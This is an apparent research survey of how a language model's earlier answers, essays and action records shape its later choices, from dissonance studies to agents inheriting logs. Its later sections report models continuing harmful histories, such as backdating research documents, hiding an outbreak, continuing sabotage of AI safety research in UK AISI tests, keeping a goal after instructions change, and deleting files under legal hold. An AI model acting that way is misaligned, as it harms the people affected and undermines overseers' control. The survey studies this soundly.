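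Lehr and colleagues call the effects enormous by human standards. Measured by Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by the typical spread within the groups, the changes from the neutral essay ranged from 1.37 to 2.75, compared with 0.26 in the 39-laboratory experiment. However, human participants differ widely in their opinions, while repeated runs of one model differ much less, so the same change in ratings produces a much larger *d* for the model. In the first pilot, writing a pro-Putin essay under orders raised the model's rating of his leadership from 3.98 to 5.24 out of 7, a change of little more than one point, but *d* was 2.65. The model's ratings still changed more than the students' did, but not ten times more, as the *d* values alone would suggest.

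The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it had a choice. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin for clarity, for how positive they were and for how satisfying a like-minded reader would find them. The essays differed slightly, but adjusting for the ratings left the effect of choice almost unchanged. Differences that Claude's ratings didn't detect could still have contributed to the effect.

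### Evidence in the context

When GPT-4o rated Putin, the essay was still in its context. A model could rate someone higher simply because it is continuing from 600 words of its own praise for them. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain much of the change, including the large effect when the model had no choice. They argue that it can't explain the effect of choice, because a favorable essay is equally favorable whether or not the model chose to write it. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human sense of self, though they stress that this doesn't require consciousness and may be a kind of mimicry. Lehr and colleagues changed "cognitive consistency" in the study's title to "cognitive dissonance" when they published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

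Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context. They call the context window "a fact, not a rival hypothesis", so in their view, showing that the model responds to choice doesn't show that anything besides the context affects its answers. They add that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change those answers in extreme and unintuitive ways. They also tested whether authorship mattered, and found that favorable and hostile essays shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written them. If so, an essay can influence the model even if the model doesn't treat it as its own.

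In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny treating the model as human and say that new data invalidate their critics' evidence. The two teams disagree about both the facts and their interpretation, but neither disputes that the content of an essay in the model's context changes its next answer.

The effect of choice shows that GPT-4o's ratings depended on the circumstances in which it wrote the essay as well as on whether the essay favored Putin. It also counts against the idea that the model was only trying to please the user, since its ratings changed less when the user insisted on a favorable essay than when the user offered a choice.

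Still, the two prompts differed in several ways besides choice. One repeated an order, while the other mentioned essays that the researchers had already collected. Putting the same essay after each prompt and comparing the ratings could help show which difference mattered.

A simpler possible explanation than a sense of self is that models learn from text full of people who mean what they volunteer and don't mean what they are forced to say. A model that learned this pattern would give less weight to an essay written after "I insist", just as Bem's observer gives less weight to paid praise. It could do the same for an essay by anyone else. The model may also have learned the pattern from psychology textbooks, many of which describe the effect of free choice as established. This would explain why GPT-4o behaved more like the people in the textbooks than like the students in the 39 laboratories.

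The researchers tested only one model, through the ChatGPT website in October 2024, and the size of the effect may not carry over to the models that run today's agents. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a LessWrong post, describes a related test with the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models received a self-contradictory description of their identity, then rated switching to a coherent one. Even these models sometimes preferred to keep the contradictory description, although the preference was weaker than in earlier models. If contradictions put strong pressure on models to resolve them, one would expect the models to prefer the coherent description.

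### Programming the theories into simulated people

Matyas and colleagues built dissonance into a model rather than looking for it there. They used Concordia, a program for simulations in which language models play characters and another part of the program describes what happens to them. Every character ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model from 2024. Each had a personality and invented childhood memories, and went through simulated versions of three classic experiments, including the peg-turning task with payments of $5 and $200.

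Before each action, the program prompted the model with different questions depending on the type of character. For Festinger characters, the model listed the character's relevant attitudes and beliefs, then checked whether they conflicted with each other or with what the character was doing. If it found an important conflict, it proposed three ways to resolve it, picked the most plausible and saved the result to memory as a thought. For Aronson characters, the model followed the same steps but counted only conflicts that threatened the character's view of itself as moral or competent. For Bem characters, the model answered three questions: what kind of person the character is, what kind of situation this is, and what such a person would do in it. A fourth type, the baseline, had no such questions.

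All three theories reproduced the 1959 experiment's finding that people paid $1 to lie rated the task as more enjoyable than people paid $20 did. The table compares the average enjoyment rating from 50 simulations per condition with the original results for $1, $20 and no lie.

| Condition | Original | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
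| Large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| No lie | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |

In another experiment, the characters learned they would have to eat a dead earthworm, waited ten minutes, then learned they could measure it instead. In the original study, 80% of participants ate the worm anyway. So did 60% of the Festinger characters, 78% of the Aronson characters and 86% of the Bem characters, but none of the baseline characters.

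This success is weak evidence of what language models do on their own. Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting the simulations until the known effects appeared. The prompt for the Festinger characters also stated that people usually rationalize what they have done instead of reversing it, which is close to the result the experiment was meant to produce. A model could follow that prompt and act out the theory without any tendency to rationalize on its own.

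The researchers made extensive adjustments. At first, many characters turned the boring task into a meditation exercise and enjoyed it, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it tedious. Characters also helped the stressed experimenter out of kindness, whatever the payment, until the program repeatedly reminded them how small or generous the sum was. Some objected to the worm experiment on ethical grounds. Matyas and colleagues regard the need for these adjustments as a finding in itself, because it shows how much the original theories leave unspecified about the situations in which they apply.

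Three different sets of rules also produced much the same behavior, so a model's behavior alone could not show which rules, if any, produced it. A test of self-affirmation partly distinguished them. People who first write about a value important to them usually change their attitudes less in these experiments. The Aronson characters showed this reduction whether or not the value was relevant to the task, while the Festinger and Bem characters showed it only when the value was relevant.

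Ratings from the baseline characters, which are the closest to an ordinary model, suggest an attitude change, although Matyas and colleagues report none. Baseline characters who had agreed to praise the task rated it 1.15 or 1.33, compared with 0.40 for those who had only agreed to describe it. They did not respond to the size of the payment as people do. The money itself may have improved their ratings, but the result also fits the simpler explanation of the GPT-4o study, that a favorable statement in the context leads to a more favorable answer.

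The programmed characters resemble some real agents. An operator could have an agent ask itself "What kind of agent am I?" before each action and answer from its old posts. Such an agent would probably act consistently with the posts because the operator set it up to consult them, rather than because writing them had changed its attitude.

### What each account predicts for an agent's old posts

None of these experiments involved publication, so any conclusion about agents that publish is an inference. Suppose the firm's agent rereads its post, "I always ask before deleting files", and then finds a log entry showing that it deleted a folder last week without asking. A colleague now wants another folder deleted.

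Dissonance theory predicts that the agent will try to resolve the contradiction, though not necessarily by returning to its rule. It might decide that last week's folder was worthless, or that the rule never applied to temporary files. The change should be greatest when the log contains no outside reason for the deletion, such as an order from the manager. Until the agent finds the log entry, it has no contradiction to resolve, so rereading the post should have little effect. Under Aronson's version, this contradiction matters because it makes the agent look careless or dishonest. A broken promise to use shorter file names should matter much less, and a note from the manager praising the agent's reliability might reduce the effect.

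If the agent infers its attitudes from its own behavior, as self-perception theory describes, both the post and the log are evidence about what kind of agent it is. The post should have the most influence when the agent knows little else about itself, and less as contrary actions build up in the record. A post that the operator ordered should also have less influence than one the agent volunteered, but a saved post often doesn't include the instruction that produced it. GPT-4o had the researchers' order in its context along with the essay, whereas an agent that retrieves only the post can't tell whether it was told to write it, and might give an ordered post as much weight as a voluntary one.

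Impression management predicts that the agent will keep to its rule when the context indicates that a reader of the post will see what it does next. The same statement in a private note should have less effect. Neither GPT-4o study nor the Concordia simulations varied who would see the model's answers, so they don't test this prediction.

The simplest explanation is that the post affects the agent only as text in its context, without involving any sense of self. It makes careful behavior more likely in the same way that a similar sentence by another agent would. An experimenter could test this by showing the agent the same post under its own name and under a stranger's. If the explanation is right, the agent should ask before deleting a folder equally often in both cases.

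## How does a model's earlier answer affect its next one?

A blog post is hard to test because it contains hundreds of words, and any of them could change what an agent does next. Some researchers have therefore studied one-word answers and measured how they change a model's answer to the next question. Others have kept a statement the same and changed who supposedly made it. All of these experiments take place within a single conversation, usually with the earlier statement still in the model's context.

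### Changing one word

People's answers depend on what a pollster has just asked them. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore. When Gallup asked about Clinton first, 50% of respondents called him honest and trustworthy, but 57% did when it asked about him right after Gore. Gore's figure was 68% when Gallup asked about him first and 60% when it asked about him second. The poll can't show whether people were reacting to the earlier question or to their own answer, because everyone who heard the question also answered it.

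With a language model, an experimenter can keep the question and change only the answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this with 22 models with public weights. The study used six yes/no questions on each of 120 subjects, including activities, foods, animals and social groups such as lawyers. Armstrong paired every question with every other question on the same subject, in both orders, which gave 3,600 pairs. In one pair, "Is chess a sport?" comes before "Is chess mainly a hobby?"

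Each conversation began with a system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first. The prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. The first question came next, then a Yes or No that Armstrong had written into the model's own turn, and then the second question. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that word, so any difference in the second answer came from it.

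Armstrong calls this difference the coupling between the two questions. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. Log-odds are zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when Yes is more likely. The coupling is the log-odds of Yes to the second question after an earlier Yes, minus the log-odds of Yes after an earlier No:

$$\kappa = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{earlier Yes})}{P(\text{No}\mid\text{earlier Yes})} - \log\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{earlier No})}{P(\text{No}\mid\text{earlier No})}$$

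Suppose the coupling is 1 and the log-odds of the next answer being Yes are centered on 0. The log-odds are then 0.5 after an earlier Yes and −0.5 after an earlier No, which gives probabilities of about 62% and 38%. The same coupling changes the probability much less when the model is already nearly certain. If the log-odds are centered on 5, the probabilities are 99.6% and 98.9%.

In about two thirds of the pairs of questions that Armstrong used to test the instruction-trained models, the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when asked that question alone. Kang found that one of these models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was almost completely certain of its answers for 17 of 18 pairs. A large coupling therefore doesn't always mean that the model changes its answer. Still, the earlier answer changed the probability of Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage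 points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

### A shared direction inside the models

A model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Researchers treat this list as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Armstrong recorded the position at the first answer when it was Yes and again when it was No, then subtracted the No position from the Yes position. The result points from No to Yes, and Armstrong calls it the question's commitment direction.

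The more closely the arrows for two questions lined up, the more positive their coupling tended to be. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect match. Armstrong also tested 12 of the networks with random weights, and the correlation nearly vanished in 10, so the pattern depends largely on training.

Armstrong then averaged the arrows into one direction for each model and removed that direction by setting the model's position along it to a typical value. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, whereas removing a random direction from the instruction-trained models left at least 75%. A single direction therefore accounted for most of the effect across different topics, including tomatoes and lawyers.

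The word "commitment" may be too strong. The direction from No to Yes includes any effect of having just read "Yes", whether or not the model treats the answer as its own. Removing the direction also changed some answers to questions asked on their own, with no earlier answer to be consistent with. Armstrong found a gentler way to remove it, which did little damage to general abilities and left at least 90% of these answers unchanged in 16 of the 19 instruction-trained models. But two Qwen3 models kept only 60% and 66% of their answers. Armstrong concludes that the direction contains part of a model's general disposition to say yes or no.

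### An earlier Yes can make a later Yes less likely

Every model had such a direction, but its effect on the next answer varied. A positive coupling means that an earlier answer makes the same answer more likely later. Coupling was positive in 100% of pairs in Qwen3-0.6B, close to half in many models, and only 12% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where an earlier Yes usually made a later Yes less likely.

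Training affects the direction of influence. Armstrong compared three models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. The share of pairs with positive coupling fell from 93% to 48% in the first model, from 74% to 52% in the second and from 63% to 44% in the third. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 started from the same base model as the second, so later training alone can produce very different results.

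To find out where the variation came from, Armstrong pushed the models' internal state by a fixed amount along the shared direction. The same push moved the second answer toward Yes on some questions and toward No on others. Whether a pair had positive or negative coupling depended mainly on the second question, not on how strongly the first answer had registered. The effect was also harder to trace to a few components in larger models. Ten attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, accounted for all of it in the smallest models, but the ten most important heads accounted for only 28% and 40% in the two largest.

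A model's instructions also influence how its earlier answer affects its next one. Armstrong repeated the experiment on six models with a system prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. The table shows the percentage of question pairs with positive coupling under each prompt.

| Model | Survey respondent | Helpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12 | 81 |
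| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19 | 33 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 56 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 47 | 49 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 48 | 46 |

In the first model, the new prompt reversed the usual direction of influence, even though the questions and inserted answers stayed the same. An agent's identity file works much like a system prompt. If an agent's model behaved like the first model, an operator could reverse the effect of an old statement by editing the identity file, without changing the statement. The other five models changed much less, so complete reversals may be uncommon.

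### Why positive coupling is not consistency

A consistent speaker who calls wolves dangerous should be less willing to call them good pets. This is negative coupling, where a Yes to one question is a reason to say No to the other. A consistent speaker would show positive coupling between "Are most lawyers honest?" and "Are most lawyers trustworthy?" For many other pairs, such as whether an activity is a game and whether it is dangerous, consistency doesn't require the answers to be related in any particular way.

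A high share of positive pairs can therefore be a sign of inconsistency. Qwen3-0.6B tended to repeat "Yes" whatever the question. It had positive coupling for every pair, so saying that an animal was dangerous made it more likely to say that the animal was a good pet.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, at the opposite extreme, isn't consistent either. Only 12% of its pairs had positive coupling. Five of the six questions about social groups ask for a favorable judgment, such as whether most members are honest, competent or respected, and pairs that combine two of these make up about 17% of all pairs. So in at least some cases, one favorable judgment about a group made another less likely.

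The same distinction applies to the firm's agent. Suppose it answers Yes to "Do you always ask before deleting files?" and someone then asks, "Will you delete this folder now, without asking?" To be consistent with its first answer, the agent has to answer No. A positive coupling would push it toward a second Yes, and so toward breaking the rule it had just confirmed.

The experiment has other limits as evidence about agents. Armstrong inserted the first answers, so a model sometimes had to continue from an opinion it would never have given, and it might react differently to an answer of its own. Every answer was a single word, whereas a post gives reasons and exceptions. All the models were open-weight, because measuring internal states requires access to the weights, and the largest had about 73 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The Claude models behind Wick and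 Claude's Corner were not tested. The second question followed immediately, so the experiment can't show how long the first answer's influence lasts.

### Does it matter whose answer it was?

Armstrong calls the effect "self-commitment", but the same word from a user might have had just as much influence. The first answer always appeared in the model's own turn, so the results can't rule this out.

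Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether it matters who wrote the earlier answer. They began by asking models the same question twice. A typical question was whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak was 16.8 or 25.3. After the model chose, a second prompt asked for a final answer, with the first answer either left visible or replaced with "xx". In most versions, this prompt also included advice from another model and that model's supposed accuracy. The researchers made up both the model and its advice, so they could control whether it agreed with the first answer.

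The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its answer in an average of 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When it received no advice, it never changed a visible answer. Some of the changes to hidden answers were random, since an unsure model may answer differently each time. But seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, even though this gave the model no new information about where the city was.

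Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people, who tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it and worse of the one they rejected. The researchers suggest that a model may treat its visible choice as a stand-in for the evidence behind it, in effect counting that evidence twice. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview showed the same bias. Across all kinds of advice, o1-preview changed 18.1% of its answers when they were visible and 42.6% when they were hidden.

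In one test, the model usually corrected obvious mistakes instead of simply copying what it saw. It had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer. It left about a quarter of the mistakes in place, although in some of those cases the supposed adviser had endorsed the mistake.

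The bias disappeared when the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, not a significant difference. This suggests that the model favored the earlier answer because it was its own, not merely because it was in the context. However, the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt didn't say this about the model's own answers. The model may have ignored the other answer because the prompt made it sound unreliable.

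A larger experiment found that telling models who wrote an answer made much less difference. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed models the same proposed answer and told them that they had written it, that another assistant had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Across 40 versions of various models, reliability ratings on a seven-point scale were only 0.10 points higher for answers labeled as the model's own than for answers labeled as another model's. Part of that gap probably came from models marking down the other model's answers rather than favoring their own.

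The higher ratings didn't consistently make models worse at correcting mistakes. In one comparison, 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the test was too easy to reveal a difference. Satla and Nagaraj also used 60 public reasoning questions, on which models made more mistakes. Final accuracy differed little between the two labels, and the direction of the difference was uncertain.

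These results may differ because some proposed answers were easier for the models to check than others. A model can rework a logic puzzle and find the mistake, whoever made it, but it can't work out the latitude of a small town it barely knows. Satla and Nagaraj likewise suggest that strong evidence in the task may override any preference for a source. If so, authorship should matter more for a statement such as "I am a patient agent", which a model can't check by calculation. But in the GPT-4o essay study, where the ratings were also matters of opinion, the critics found that essays shifted the ratings regardless of who had written them, and nobody has yet reconciled these results.

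### Where the statement appears

Chat programs mark each piece of text as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system, which signals authorship even when the text names no author. Models learn to treat these sources differently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own.

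Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether these marks affect how likely a model is to point out a mistake. They placed a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in what looked like the model's own reasoning, then asked it to check the work. In other versions, they presented the identical claim as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each.

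In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of these changes made the model significantly more likely to identify and reject the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never identified and rejected a mistake in an arithmetic problem when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when the mistake also appeared as a memory entry. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could recognize the mistakes but seldom treated a line of their own reasoning as something to reject.

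The comparison changed more than the claim's source. The other versions kept the original claim in place and repeated it, which may have drawn attention to it. Further tests with one model indicated that setting the claim apart, for instance with brackets, explained part of the increase in objections, and that labeling the source added more. The measure also counted only explicit objections. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so the increase doesn't mean that they solved many more problems.

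The finding suggests that a persistent agent could respond differently to something it wrote earlier depending on how the program loads it. A sentence in the current transcript looks like the agent's own words, while a saved post may arrive as a tool result or a memory entry. The agent might disagree more readily with the saved post.

### Giving way to contrary advice

Models that stick to an answer when nobody objects can still abandon it quickly when someone does. Kumaran and colleagues measured the percentage of cases in which each model changed its answer when the supposed adviser disagreed.

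| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | 36.2 |

Seeing its own earlier answer made a large difference to every model except GPT-4o. When GPT-4o could see its earlier answer, it changed it only 0.7% of the time without advice, but more than 80% of the time when the adviser disagreed.

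Changing an answer is often reasonable when a reliable adviser disagrees, so the researchers compared the models with an ideal reasoner who follows the rules of probability. Suppose the model is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The ideal reasoner's confidence in the original answer should then be:

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.30}{0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70} \approx 0.56$$

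In this example, the model should lose about 19 percentage points of confidence and keep its answer. When the adviser disagreed and Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. Here, a drop that large would take the model from 75% to about 26%, and it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, the model's confidence rose only slightly more than it should have. Even when the model could see its first answer, contrary advice had about twice the effect it should have had, after allowing for the confidence that seeing the answer added.

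The models gave contrary evidence too much weight, which is the opposite of lock-in. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too ready to defer to others. If agents behave the same way, one critical reply to a post might change an agent's position more than the post had strengthened it.

### False records of a choice

An incorrect record of an earlier choice can also affect a later choice. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many confidently explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness."

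Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the procedure with 50 people who were choosing the better of two chatbot replies. On 4 of 20 trials, the next page showed the rejected reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Participants did not point out 91% of the swaps. Wu also cites experiments in which false feedback changed what people did or planned to do afterward. People who believed they had chosen a face tended to choose it again later, and people who defended political views they had never expressed changed how they intended to vote.

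Wu then gave a similar test to 15 language models. Each model chose between two replies and explained its choice. The experimenter then calmly congratulated it on choosing the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine of the models accepted the false claim about their choice in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of cases, and sometimes invented reasons that contradicted their earlier explanation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, first called a reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant".

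Most of the models did much better than the people, but their task was easier because they could still read their original choice, while the people had to remember theirs. When the models gave only the letter of their choice, without an explanation, four of the 15 accepted the false record significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its original choice was still in the context. Writing down a reason seems to make some models less likely to accept a false account of what they chose.

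A model that could notice a false record of its choice might still abandon that choice when challenged. In a third version, the experimenter described the choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Which chatbot reply is better is partly a matter of taste, so deferring to the user isn't always a mistake. But the result fits the experiments with contrary advice, in which models often abandoned a visible earlier answer once someone disagreed.

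All of Wu's tests left the original choice in the context, whereas starting a new session would remove it. An agent that finds only a false note about an earlier decision may have nothing to check the note against. It may never have made a hidden choice that the note could contradict. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives the example of a model that agrees to pick a secret number and replies only "DONE". If it later says the number was 7, that doesn't show it had settled on 7 before anyone asked.

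## When does a model continue a past course of action?

An agent's records mostly describe what it did, such as deleting a folder, issuing a refund or sending a misleading email. When the agent reads those records before its next decision, it could treat an earlier action as a mistake to correct or a pattern to follow. Researchers usually test this by writing the records themselves and seeing what the model does next.

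### Three harmful steps and a choice

Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 short scenarios for *History Anchors*, set in ten fields including healthcare, finance and academic integrity. Each described three harmful actions already taken. In one, a student has bought a leaked exam and used it to plan their studying. Each scenario then offered four next steps. Two were safe, such as telling the instructor or asking someone to review the matter, and the other two continued the harmful course or made it worse.

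Seventeen models from five companies answered every scenario twice, first with instructions to choose an action, then with an added sentence requiring their behavior to stay consistent with the strategy in the history. The table shows how often ten of the models chose a harmful action.

| Model | Neutral instructions (%) | Told to stay consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 98 |
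| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76 | 100 |

Under neutral instructions, the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models never continued the harmful course. With the extra sentence, they chose a harmful action in 91 to 98% of scenarios, and the action was sometimes worse than anything in the history. In one scenario, a graduate student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and an advisor asks for the raw data. Nine models, including both of the larger Claude models, chose to backdate a document to make the exclusions look planned.

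The smaller Anthropic and OpenAI models mostly resisted. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that larger models are better at picking up a pattern from examples, which helps them in long tasks but also helps them continue a harmful pattern. The smaller models may also have given the extra sentence less weight. But being smaller didn't reliably protect a model. In a scenario about hiding a disease outbreak, 16 of the 17 models, including Haiku 4.5, chose a harmful action when told to stay consistent.

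A few models often continued without being told to. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so 76% of the time, but this was partly due to the order of the options, since the rate fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged them. No test combined the neutral instructions with a harmless history, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 47% came from the history.

Telling models to stay consistent did little harm by itself. When all three earlier actions were safe, no model given this instruction chose a harmful action in more than 8% of scenarios. One harmful action in the history raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate from 4% to 100%. GPT-5.5's rate stayed at 3% or below after one harmful action and reached 76% after two. These rates are approximate because each model answered each scenario once. In this second experiment, Opus 4.7 chose harmful actions about 70% of the time after three harmful steps,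 compared with 91% in the first experiment.

### A record and a demand to match it

The strongest models continued the harmful course only when they received both a record of past conduct and a sentence demanding that they match it. Without that sentence, they went back to choosing safe actions, even though they could still see the harmful history. They were therefore following an instruction, which is different from being locked in by the record.

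An identity file that stresses continuity might have the same effect as the extra sentence, since a line such as "stay true to how you have always worked" means much the same thing. If the agent's log contained harmful steps, that line could lead the agent to repeat them. This is an inference, because Rodríguez Salgado didn't test identity files. Real identity files also set limits, which might outweigh a general request for continuity. A guide like Envoy9's, which protects a recognizable voice but lets opinions change, puts less pressure on the agent to repeat its past conduct.

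Posts could differ in the same way. "I asked before clearing the folder on Monday" records one event. "I always ask before deleting files" is closer to a rule, and an agent that rereads it might treat it as an instruction.

The experiment was also very different from an agent's ordinary work. Rodríguez Salgado turned off the models' reasoning wherever possible, so they answered without first working through the problem. The histories were short summaries he wrote, and the models picked an action from a list without carrying it out.

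UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a more realistic test. It placed four Claude models partway through research tasks in which earlier steps had begun to sabotage AI safety research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none. These rates may understate how often the models would continue sabotage they had begun themselves. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) presents early evidence that models in such tests can often tell that they didn't write the earlier steps, which might make them more likely to stop.

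### Telling an agent to commit

An instruction can also ask an agent to commit to its current approach, whatever that is. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested this with Llama-3.1-70B, which searched for documents to answer 100 questions. In one version, they told the agent at the third step to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. In a second, they inserted neutral filler of the same length at that step, and in a third, they inserted nothing. The agent answered each question ten times in each version.

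Mehta and Datta measured how much the number of steps varied across the ten runs, dividing the standard deviation by the average.

| Text inserted at step 3 | Variation in number of steps | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3 |
| Neutral filler | 0.132 | 90.2 |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8 |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler. It reduced variation by 15% compared with inserting nothing, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent's accuracy did not improve.

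Repeated runs became more alike in the experiment, but this doesn't show that any single run ignored evidence against its first idea. Mehta and Datta use the term "premature commitment" for when an agent settles so early that it misses a useful correction, but they didn't observe this directly. They also found that the model's internal states were about as similar across runs for questions the agent reliably got wrong as for those it reliably got right, so an agent that behaves consistently isn't necessarily correct.

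### Following a record without being told to

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would follow a record without being asked. Each model was told to maximize profit for a fictional hedge fund, while stakeholders sent messages urging it to invest in companies with lower emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted toward the stakeholders' goal, but the newer models kept pursuing profit.

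The researchers then gave the newer models GPT-4o mini's record and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure from the start, now drifted too, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to maximizing profit. When the task was instead to sort patients in a simulated emergency room, most of the models recovered fully from the inherited record.

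Another test used each model's own record of pursuing profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the model's instructions to make minimizing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason at length before acting.

This result comes closer to lock-in, because a model's past conduct continued to guide it after its instructions had changed. However, the researchers edited the original instructions without announcing the change, so the models that failed to switch may not have noticed it. The test also didn't include the same record from another model, so it can't show whether the models followed the record because it was their own.

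### When a correct decision sets a bad precedent

An agent can make a mistake even when its record contains none. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave 13 open-weight models lists of ten requests, such as deleting files or approving refunds. The seventh request was always forbidden. In the file task, for example, it was to delete a file under a legal hold, which nobody was allowed to delete. In one version of the list, the third request was to delete a similar file whose hold had been lifted, so the model could properly delete it. In the other, it was to delete an ordinary file.

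The similar file made the later violation much more common in some models. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning wrongly acted on the seventh item in 5% of lists when the third item was ordinary and in 53% when it was the similar file. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 0.5% and 23%. The rate rose in all 13 models, although the increase in two of the least affected could have been due to chance.

Tian and colleagues let the models make the earlier decision themselves, which most studies of this kind do not. To test whether this decision caused the later behavior, they edited the record to show that the models had skipped the similar item instead of acting on it. The models then became more likely to skip the restricted item too. Making the same edit for an ordinary item had only about a fifth of that effect.

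The models mostly misapplied the rule rather than knowingly breaking it. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most models that went on to release the restricted item had first labeled it allowed. Writing each item's current status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested.

The firm's agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose the manager tells it to delete a temporary folder without asking first. The agent's record then includes a deletion it made without asking, and on Thursday it might delete another folder the same way, despite its post about always asking. Tian and colleagues tested only single sessions, mostly with reasoning turned off, so this too is an inference. They did find the same pattern in a simulated telephone company, in four models that could reason first.

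### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Long tasks give an agent many chances to read its own errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this by giving models a list of words, each with a number. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

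The more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Larger models were better at handling a long history, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right. But their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to the history.

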